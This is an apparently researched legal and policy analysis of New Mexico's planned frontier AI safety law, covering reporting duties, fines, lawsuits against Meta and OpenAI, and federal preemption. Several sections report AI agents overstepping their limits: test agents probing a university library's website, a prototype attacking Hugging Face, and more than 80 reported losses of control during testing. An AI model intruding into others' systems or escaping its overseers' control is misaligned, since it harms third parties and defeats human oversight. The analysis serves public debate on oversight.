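On January 29, 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure and for their foreign resellers. According to the law firm Akin (2024), these companies would have had to verify their customers' identities and report any deal that might let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Ankura's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI* (2024) lists the minimum customer details as name, address, source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used to manage the account.

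The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal rested partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and partly on an order about malicious cyber activity that Trump signed in 2021.

Commerce has since chosen a different approach. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, companies need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says sellers are expected to keep records of how foreign data centers check their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule aims to keep foreign adversaries from using advanced chips remotely.

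New Mexico wants to know when a familiar American company's systems do something unexpected. Neither federal rule would provide that information, because both concern who the customer is, and Project Jupiter's customer is already known to be OpenAI.

### A narrower duty

New Mexico still has to decide which data centers to cover, a problem that federal drafters solved. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Congress did not pass, would have covered machines at one site with a combined capacity of 10^20 operations a second and connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The 2023 executive order used the same two figures. This test would exclude a university's computing center or a small web host, and an operator could apply it by counting its chips.

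"Anomalous" needs the same treatment. An operator can recognize when total chip-hours near the legal threshold, or when a cluster that should have no outside connection makes one, but it cannot reliably recognize a model that is out of control. With a short list of events that operators can recognize, they would know what to look for, and the state could fairly require them to monitor for those events.

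Even a well-drafted duty would cover only data centers in New Mexico. Project Jupiter is one of several sites in Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank. OpenAI could train a model at another site and use the New Mexico chips to answer users' requests, which would be much easier than moving the buildings. Having to send the state a few figures probably wouldn't make OpenAI move its training, but an open-ended duty that exposed its plans might. The 30-day filing and the 24-hour report could avoid this weakness if the bill applied them to the developer, wherever its computers are.

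## How would the law be enforced, and what can the attorney general do without it?

The new Office of Online Safety Monitor inside the NMDOJ would enforce the frontier law by imposing fines and recovering the state's costs, but Torrez and Serrato have not said how large the fines would be. Torrez already has a consumer protection law, which the state used to win a $25 billion judgment against Meta in October 2026. But that law punishes deception, so it is poorly suited to cases where AI agents probe a library's website.

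### The new office

According to KANW, the online safety bill announced on September 23 would also create an Office of the Online Safety Monitor inside the NMDOJ, to investigate violations that could cost repeat offenders up to $150,000. This is almost certainly the same office that the AI bill would create. Its staff might have to check whether apps silence teenagers' notifications overnight and also read OpenAI's plans for its next training run, two tasks that require very different expertise. The drafters should make sure that either bill can create the office on its own, in case the other fails.

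The officials have not said how many people the office would employ, what it would cost, or whether it would hire engineers. New York and Illinois charge large developers to cover the cost of their programs, and New Mexico could do the same. It probably shouldn't count on fines to fund the office. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that, according to Torrez, the state constitution dedicates penalties under the existing consumer law to school construction and other capital projects. Fines under the frontier law might go the same way.

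Because the office would be part of the NMDOJ, a company that reports an incident within 24 hours would be giving evidence to the department that may sue it. In California, the emergency office receives the reports and the attorney general brings the lawsuits. In Illinois, developers report to both the emergency agency and the attorney general. New Mexico's arrangement would save time in a serious case, but companies' lawyers would probably write more guarded reports.

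### How large would the fines be?

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, but only for large frontier developers. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amended RAISE Act cut them to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois figures come from National Law Review.

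| | Maximum fine | Who can seek it |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | Attorney general only |
| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general |
| Illinois | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney general only |
| New Mexico, as announced | Not reported | NMDOJ |

These sums are small for the companies concerned. A developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in yearly revenue, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours.

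Daily fines are another possible approach. The sponsors' last AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, would have fined companies up to $15,000 per violation for each day they were out of compliance, according to an NMDOJ fact sheet cited in Daily Lobo's *NM AG announces legislation to protect victims of AI deepfakes* (2026). Serrato introduced the bill, which dealt with deepfakes, as New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 141* (2026), but it failed.

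A daily fine would suit a reporting rule. If OpenAI had discovered the library probes as they happened, its report under the 24-hour rule would have been 119 days late when the news broke, and the fine could have reached:

119 days × $15,000 = $1,785,000

That is more than the California maximum for one missed report. Daily fines also give a company that has already missed the deadline more reason to hurry than a flat fine does. Serrato said on October 1 that "penalties for waiting" were incredibly important, so she may have something like this in mind.

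Even a large fine deters little if the state rarely learns of violations. A company that sees a one-in-ten chance of discovery would treat a $1 million fine as an expected cost of about $100,000, and may decide that the bad publicity from reporting would be worse. The library case became public only because the agents had used a scanning service that published its records. The bill could encourage reporting by setting a much higher fine for deliberate concealment than for a late report.

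It is also unclear whether private persons could sue. Illinois bars such suits, and California lets only the attorney general seek fines. Under a law of that kind, a company whose systems were damaged by an AI agent would have to rely on ordinary claims such as negligence.

### Billing a company for the state's response

Cost recovery differs from a fine because the amount depends on what the state spent. The state would have to show that an AI company caused an incident and how much the state spent responding to it.

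At the University of New Mexico the sum would be tiny. KANW reported only an internal investigation and outreach to the collection's host. Nobody had to restore data or replace equipment. If ten employees had each spent two working days on it, at $75 an hour, the bill would be:

10 × 16 hours × $75 = $12,000

The NMDOJ could add its own investigators' time, provided the bill counts both the department and a public university as "the state". But it might recover nothing if the bill uses the other states' definition of a "critical safety incident", which the library case would almost certainly not meet.

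The power would matter much more after a serious attack. If an AI company's agents, rather than a human gang, had carried out October's ransomware attack on the university's Health Sciences Center, the state could have claimed the cost of emergency staff, outside security experts and repairing the center's systems. A fine capped at $1 million might not have covered those costs.

KANW's wording, an incident that "an AI company caused", leaves unclear whether the state would have to prove that the company was careless. The federal Superfund law on hazardous waste lets governments recover cleanup costs without proving negligence. A similar rule would suit AI incidents, because the company holds most of the evidence of carelessness. Developers would object that they could then owe money for an accident that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. They would also owe money when a criminal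 misused their model, unless the bill defined "caused" more narrowly.

For minor incidents like the one at the library, then, fines would have to provide nearly all the deterrence.

### The Unfair Practices Act and the Meta judgments

New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, which dates from the late 1960s, prohibits businesses from knowingly making false or misleading statements that tend to deceive people in connection with selling, leasing, renting or lending goods or services. It also prohibits "unconscionable" practices, which include taking advantage of people's lack of knowledge to a grossly unfair degree. The jury in one of the Meta cases applied that meaning (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). The attorney general can seek a court order to stop a practice and up to $5,000 for each willful violation.

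The $375 million verdict of March 2026 shows how such a modest figure can add up. According to Prokop (2026), in *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, the jury awarded the maximum on two counts, misrepresentation and unconscionable practices, for each of 37,500 users in New Mexico:

37,500 users × 2 counts = 75,000 violations

75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million

The state had asked for more than $2 billion, based on all 207,800 teenagers who used Meta's sites each month. At the $50,000 maximum that Torrez proposed in September for a separate consumer protection bill, the same 75,000 violations would have cost Meta $3.75 billion. Torrez put the figure at around $3 billion, but he was adjusting the old maximum for inflation, which implies about $40,000 per violation.

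Meta said it would appeal the verdict. In the trial's second part, the NMDOJ argued that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, and in August the judge added $567 million.

In September, a different jury found in the larger case that Meta had willfully misled New Mexicans almost 43.9 million times about matters such as privacy and hate speech on Facebook. The maximum penalty was nearly $219.5 billion. In October, Judge Francis Mathew found that the violations justified the maximum but reduced the total to $25 billion, about $570 per violation. Meta has signaled that it will appeal. Torrez expects the appeal to take three or four years, with interest running at 15% a year.

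These results weaken Torrez's argument that the $5,000 maximum is too low, at least for companies that deceive large numbers of people. Mathew imposed only about 11% of what the law allowed, so a higher maximum would probably have made no difference. The maximum does matter when there are few violations. If each of the seven library probes were a violation, the state could get at most $35,000 under current law, or $350,000 under Torrez's proposal.

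### The letter to Sam Altman

On October 1, the day he announced the frontier bill, Torrez wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for documents with more details about the university incident. He said he was seeking "voluntary cooperation", but KANW reported that he reserved the right to sue under the Unfair Practices Act. No reply from OpenAI is public, and Torrez has not announced a lawsuit over the library.

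Torrez could have used a stronger tool than a letter. The act lets the attorney general demand documents before suing, if they are relevant to a probable violation. But he would have had to say what that violation might be, which would have been difficult a week after the news broke.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI within a day or two of Torrez's letter, seeking information about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He later alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, a voluntary request from a smaller state is unlikely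 to produce more than his subpoenas did.

### Can a failed probe deceive a consumer?

The Unfair Practices Act doesn't fit the probes themselves well, because the agents weren't selling anything to the university and made no claim about a product. An intrusion is closer to a computer crime, a comparison the attorneys general made in their September letter to Congress: "When humans engage in such activity, they violate criminal law." But a prosecutor would generally have to prove what someone at OpenAI knew or intended, and nobody has suggested that an employee told the agents to probe the library.

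Torrez would have a better case if he sued over what OpenAI told its customers. If the company assured people that it kept its models under close control when it knew that it did not, those assurances could be the violation, and the library probes would be evidence that they were false. Torrez would need to find particular statements, show that OpenAI knew they were misleading when it made them, and connect them to a sale of ChatGPT in New Mexico.

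The potential penalty would then depend on how the court counted. Suppose a jury found that one misleading assurance had deceived 100,000 New Mexican users of ChatGPT:

100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million

A law like California's would allow a penalty of at most $1 million for a single missed report. The old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI far more than a new frontier law, but only if the state could prove deception on that scale.

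Meta's appeal may decide how hard that is. In the $25 billion case, New Mexico argued that the company's public statements had deceived the state's whole population, not only Facebook users, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. Meta's lawyer answered that the jury had not found that any New Mexican heard, saw or was harmed by the statements. If the higher courts require such proof, a case against OpenAI would be much weaker, because few New Mexicans have probably read the company's descriptions of its testing environments, while millions of people have heard Mark Zuckerberg talk about privacy.

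Meta also objects on free speech grounds. Its chief legal officer, CJ Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt "to impose a tax on speech", as Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'* reports. A law that punishes only misleading promises gives companies a reason to promise less. An AI developer that said nothing about its safeguards would be hard to sue for deception, even if it had none.

Other states' suits against OpenAI fit consumer law more easily because they concern its customers. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, alleges that OpenAI used deceptive marketing and concealed features that make its chatbot simulate compassion, according to KJZZ's *Mayes sues OpenAI, says chatbot exposes Arizona kids to serious harms* (2026). The target at the University of New Mexico, by contrast, had no part in whatever task the agents were doing.

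### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. His central allegation is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

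California has a frontier AI law, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its cover. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. He also alleges that it let agents enter other people's systems without permission. A practice can be "unfair" or "unlawful" without deceiving a customer, so this law can apply more directly to the alleged intrusions than New Mexico's can.

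The other is the law on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarizes the argument that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. New Mexico has just used a public nuisance claim against Meta, and that claim may be Torrez's best model for a suit over AI agents because it does not depend on anyone having believed a promise. But one failed attempt on one library would hardly show harm to a considerable number of people, so he would have to present it as part of a wider pattern.

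Bonta has evidence of such a pattern. He alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number came from OpenAI, and it does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. It is not publicly known whether the number includes the library.

He wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The fines he seeks are $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be trivial:

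80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

It could be far higher if the court counted every user who relied on a misleading statement, but the court order is probably the more important part of the case. KANW's report on New Mexico's frontier bill mentions fines and cost recovery but no power to make a developer change its practices. Torrez could ask a court to order such changes under existing law, as he has in the Meta case. Mathew has yet to decide whether to impose an independent monitor in that case.

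OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

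### What a frontier law would add

Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is, in a way, an argument for legislation, because a frontier AI law would give all large developers the same duties in advance. A lawsuit binds one company after something has gone wrong.

A frontier law would also make violations easier to prove. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing models without the risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). To win such a case, Bonta would have to show only that OpenAI failed to publish a required document or to follow its own framework, not that anyone was misled. Likewise, New Mexico's office could prove a missed 30-day filing by showing that the deadline passed without one.

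The other benefit is that the state would learn about incidents. Bonta issued subpoenas and still says he does not know the full number. If companies had to report incidents, New Mexico would get that information without a dispute over each document, and it could fine a company for withholding it.

In California's view, its frontier law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report even the attack on Hugging Face. If New Mexico copies SB 53's definition of an incident, Torrez will have much the same powers in a case like the library's as he has now. The bill should state that it does not replace the Unfair Practices Act or the law of public nuisance. Otherwise, a company that had filed its forms on time might argue that the new law was the state's only remedy.

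## Has the federal government failed to act, and could it block the state?

Congress has not passed a law on the safety of frontier models, so Torrez is right about federal inaction on the point that matters most for his bill. But other parts of the federal government test models before release if the developer agrees, and have opened investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but he cannot override a state law by executive order. Congress could, and a court could strike down parts of the New Mexico plan as unconstitutional.

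### The attorneys general's letter

A week before he announced the bill, Torrez signed a five-page letter urging congressional leaders of both parties to regulate the AI industry immediately. Reports disagree about the letter's date and the number of signers. KANW dated it September 23, but an earlier KANW article said it went out on Thursday, which was September 24. The later date is more likely, because the letter mentions the attempt on the University of New Mexico, which became public only on the 23rd. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026) also gives the 24th. It counts 26 attorneys general, while most reports say 25. ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026) supports the count of 26, since it lists 24 states, the District of Columbia and American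 Samoa.

The attorneys general wrote that they were already using state laws against AI developers but needed federal oversight to prevent future disasters. They asked Congress for comprehensive, continuous safety protocols and for federal oversight of safety testing. They also wanted countries to cooperate on the pace of AI development and company leaders to be able to make safety decisions without having to maximize profit, according to Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*.

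Two other requests, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office summarized them, were that a federal law must not preempt state AI regulation and must let state attorneys general enforce the federal rules. Torrez was therefore asking Congress to regulate alongside New Mexico.

### What federal bodies have done

By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was in a different committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of its sponsors, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor any similar bill had become law by early December.

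The executive branch has relied on voluntary measures. On June 2, Trump signed an order that asks some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review their frontier models before release. The order does not require licensing or pre-clearance, as Mitchell (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump had postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Under the order, the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also has agreements with major developers to test models for national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, before release, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation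 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

New Mexico's filing would also involve a 30-day period, but it would be mandatory and would come before training. The federal review comes when a model is nearly ready for customers, so officials can test it. But the federal review might not cover a model that a company never plans to release, such as the prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

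CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios later reported that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and set a deadline of October 1, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

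Trump argues that no new law is necessary. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, he said on September 14 that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, and that restrictions could help China. The FTC's subpoenas give his position some support. But existing powers are mostly useful once investigators know that something has happened. The charge of inaction is fair on disclosure, because nothing the federal government has done would have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the library.

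### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides state law. Courts recognize several ways in which this can happen:

- **Express preemption.** Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject.
- **Conflict preemption.** A company cannot obey both laws, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to do.
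- **Field preemption.** Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it has left no room for the states.

A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because the power to do so had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. For the same reason, a president cannot repeal state AI laws, but can tell federal lawyers to challenge them.

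Torrez went further in January 2026, saying the administration would have no grounds to sue unless Congress barred states from regulating AI, according to KUNM. He was right that an executive order can't preempt state law by itself, but a state law can also violate the Constitution directly. The Justice Department made that kind of argument against Colorado three months later.

### The attempts to block state AI laws

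In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Route Fifty's *New Mexico AG opposes U.S. House GOP efforts to restrict state laws* reported that Torrez joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing the ban. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican leaders tried to add a ban to the annual defense bill late that year, but Congress passed the bill without one.

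Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws. It made states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also directed other agencies to consider withholding grants. Governors and lawmakers of both parties objected, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis.

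The order also called for Congress to set a national standard that would forbid conflicting state laws, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. That would have been unnecessary if the order could forbid those laws itself. The threat to funding is more serious for a poor, rural state like New Mexico, which could lose money even if it never lost in court. But courts might stop the administration from withholding the money, because Congress, not the president, sets the conditions on federal grants.

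During 2026 the White House, the FTC and members of Congress all proposed ways to limit state laws:

- **March 20.** The White House published a legislative framework that called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It would let states keep generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers.
- **June 4.** Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. They later split it into separate bills.
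- **July 1.** The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law could implicitly preempt a state law like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).
- **July 23.** Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would preempt state rules on several aspects of frontier AI safety.

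The June 4 draft would have been especially bad for New Mexico's plan. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft let states regulate what happens at or after a model's deployment, but not how developers build it. A filing before training concerns only how developers build a model.

### The suit against Colorado

In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a state AI law for the first time. The law, Colorado's 2024 AI Act, aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as AI systems treating job applicants differently by race. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, and the department intervened on April 24. According to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the department claimed that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because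 it forced developers to discriminate in order to avoid unequal results and allowed discrimination that promoted diversity.

Cole reports in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that on the day the department moved to intervene, Colorado's attorney general agreed in a joint filing with xAI to stop enforcing the law, and the judge approved both requests within hours. On May 14, before any court had ruled on either complaint, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires notices.

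The equal protection argument would not work against New Mexico's frontier bill, because none of the announced duties concerns discrimination. But a lawsuit can change a state's policy without a judgment, especially if the state already has doubts about its law. Torrez said in January that New Mexico was prepared for any legal action the administration might take, and his department has shown in its case against Meta that it can sustain long litigation.

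### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to New Mexico

Unlike the executive order, the FRONTIER Act could displace most of New Mexico's plan. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. All covered developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, and larger ones would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use, at first for up to 45 days.

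In return, Section 9 would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," under which the federal law would displace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

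The likely effects on the New Mexico plan are as follows.

| New Mexico's proposal | FRONTIER Act as introduced | With floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment 30 days before training | Probably barred as a transparency duty | Probably survives |
| Incident report within 24 hours | Probably barred | Survives if it is more protective than the federal duty |
| Alerts from data center owners | Probably survives, because the ban covers duties on developers | Probably survives |
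| Recovery of the state's response costs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lawsuits under the Unfair Practices Act | Survives as a generally applicable law | Survives |

New Mexico could defend the reporting rule by arguing that Section 9 covers only catastrophic risks. Seven probes for an old photograph are not a catastrophic risk, so a state rule on reporting minor intrusions might fall outside the ban. That depends on whether a court applies "catastrophic-risk" to incident reporting or only to transparency, and the summary's wording allows either reading.

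Floor preemption would raise a different question, also posed in Broadband Breakfast, about who decides whether a state law is more protective. If New Mexico required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone, while the federal law allowed more time but covered near misses, each would be stricter in one respect. New Mexico could avoid the problem by making its rule at least as strict as the federal one in every respect.

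Even the original FRONTIER Act would give Torrez some of what he wants. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports from Commerce and could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, far more than the three state laws allow. Before suing, they would have to notify the US attorney general, according to the section on independent safety assessments in *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). If the federal government had already sued over the same violation, they could not bring their own case, and if it sued later, their case would be paused. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file its own case and pursue it slowly.

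### The Congress that sits from January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. The present Congress ends in early January and unfinished bills expire with it, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it.

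Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides floor preemption, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. The House's new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus also plans to help write and advance bills. The incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some future committee leaders oppose one because it would take over part of their work.

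Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators if they held only their current seats. Trump wants Congress to preempt burdensome state laws, and his March framework opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. A bill that left stricter state laws in place and let a new Commerce official write rules would conflict with both positions.

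A quick federal ban on New Mexico's law therefore seems unlikely. A Democratic Congress has little reason to pass one, and a compromise that Trump would sign could take longer than the state's legislative session. Congress could still preempt the law later as part of a deal for federal safety rules.

### Can New Mexico regulate training in another state?

Even if Congress does nothing, a developer could challenge the law under what lawyers call the dormant Commerce Clause. The argument against the 30-day filing would run roughly like this:

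1. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer that states may not unduly interfere with it even when Congress is silent.
2. A state may not directly control business that takes place wholly outside its borders.
3. Frontier developers do most of their training outside New Mexico.
4. By forbidding them to start training until 30 days after a filing, New Mexico would control that business.

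In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court weakened the second premise. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban forced farmers there to rebuild their barns or give up the California market. The producers argued that a state law with such effects outside the state is almost always invalid, even if it treats local and outside businesses alike. All nine justices rejected that rule.

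The pork decision helps New Mexico, but California was regulating a product sold in California, and a farmer who sold none there could ignore the law. As announced, New Mexico's duty begins when a company prepares to train a model, and the officials have not described any connection to sales in the state. If the law covered a company that trained in Texas and had no customers in New Mexico, the second premise would still have force, because the Court distinguished earlier cases about laws that directly regulated out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state.

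New York's law requires such a connection, but its wording would not quite work for a filing before training, because an untrained model has no users. New Mexico could instead cover developers that already sell AI services in the state or plan to offer the new model there. OpenAI would almost certainly be covered through ChatGPT alone.

Developers could also argue under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down an even-handed state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The pork producers lost on this point too, but only by five votes to four, and the majority did not agree on the reasons. A requirement to submit a filing that the state simply receives would probably pass this test. The main burden is preparing the filing, and if other states copied the rule, a company could file everywhere on the same day, so the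 waiting periods would overlap.

If New Mexico could reject an assessment, however, a state with about two million people could stop a training run that serves the whole country. That far heavier burden on interstate commerce is the best legal reason for the drafters to leave such a power out. The other duties are safer under the Commerce Clause. The data center duties apply to facilities inside the state, and the reporting rule has a strong local connection when the target of an intrusion is in New Mexico. The rule would be more vulnerable if it also required reports about intrusions in Australia.

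### Would a risk assessment be compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, even when they only have to state facts. If a law dictates the subject of the speech, a court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly written to serve a compelling interest. Courts are more lenient when a company must give factual, uncontroversial information about its own products or services. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised no fees for losing clients to mention that they might still owe court costs.

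A developer would say that a frontier risk assessment is nothing like that notice. The assessment requires predicting whether a model that has not been trained yet will help someone build a biological weapon, and experts disagree about such predictions. The company might have to state in writing that its product could kill people when it does not believe this.

The closest precedent favors the developers. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online companies to assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the assessments went to the state and not to the public. New Mexico is in the Tenth Circuit, so courts there could consider the ruling but would not have to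 follow it.

New Mexico can make a good argument that assessing whether an AI agent might break into a hospital's computers concerns conduct, whereas the California assessments pushed companies to judge, and perhaps remove, their users' lawful speech. Governments have long required companies to report on the safety of drugs, chemicals and aircraft. The argument is weaker for a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, because the danger is in the text it produces.

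The risk predictions are the part of the filing most vulnerable to this challenge. Describing planned computing power, security measures and test dates is much closer to ordinary factual reporting. The 24-hour report is safer still if it only has to describe what happened. Drafters who wanted predictions could require them in a separate section, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the rest of the law in place.

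### Can the state demand business records?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches, including searches of their records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The Court held that a hotel must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before it can be punished for refusing.

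The data center duty is the most vulnerable to this kind of challenge, because it would make a company hand over customer information or face a fine. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge in New York blocked a similar requirement that home-rental platforms give the city monthly data on their hosts. The judge found that it probably violated the Fourth Amendment, partly because it demanded so much data about so many people.

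A narrow alert requirement might survive. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld federal rules that require banks to report large cash transactions. Like New Mexico's alert duty, those rules force a business to report on its customers, but they name a specific event, while "anomalous" usage could mean almost anything. Listing a few reportable events would make New Mexico's duty look more like the banks' and less like New York City's demand for bulk data.

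An existing federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, could also preempt part of the duty. It generally forbids companies that provide computing services to the public from giving customer records to a government without legal process, the customer's consent or an emergency. It is unclear whether the act covers a cloud operator that dedicates a whole campus to one AI company. The state could reduce the risk by having the AI company consent to the reports or submit the usage figures itself.

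The pre-training filing would contain trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's secret data can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. New Mexico can require the filing and avoid most of this problem by promising to keep it confidential and doing so.

### One national rule or many state rules?

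The basic case for a national rule is that a frontier model is a national product. A developer trains it once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for all the others, whose voters have no say. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supported the June draft, warned against falling behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The federal government also has expertise that New Mexico lacks, including the classified benchmarks and the testers at CAISI. Andy Jung of the policy group TechFreedom argues in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that delay may make a national rule harder to reach, because more states will have laws to defend.

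Major developers want national rules as well. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reports. The request is partly self-interested, since one federal law would be cheaper to follow than many state laws, but it also weakens the claim that calls for uniform rules are only a cover for deregulation.
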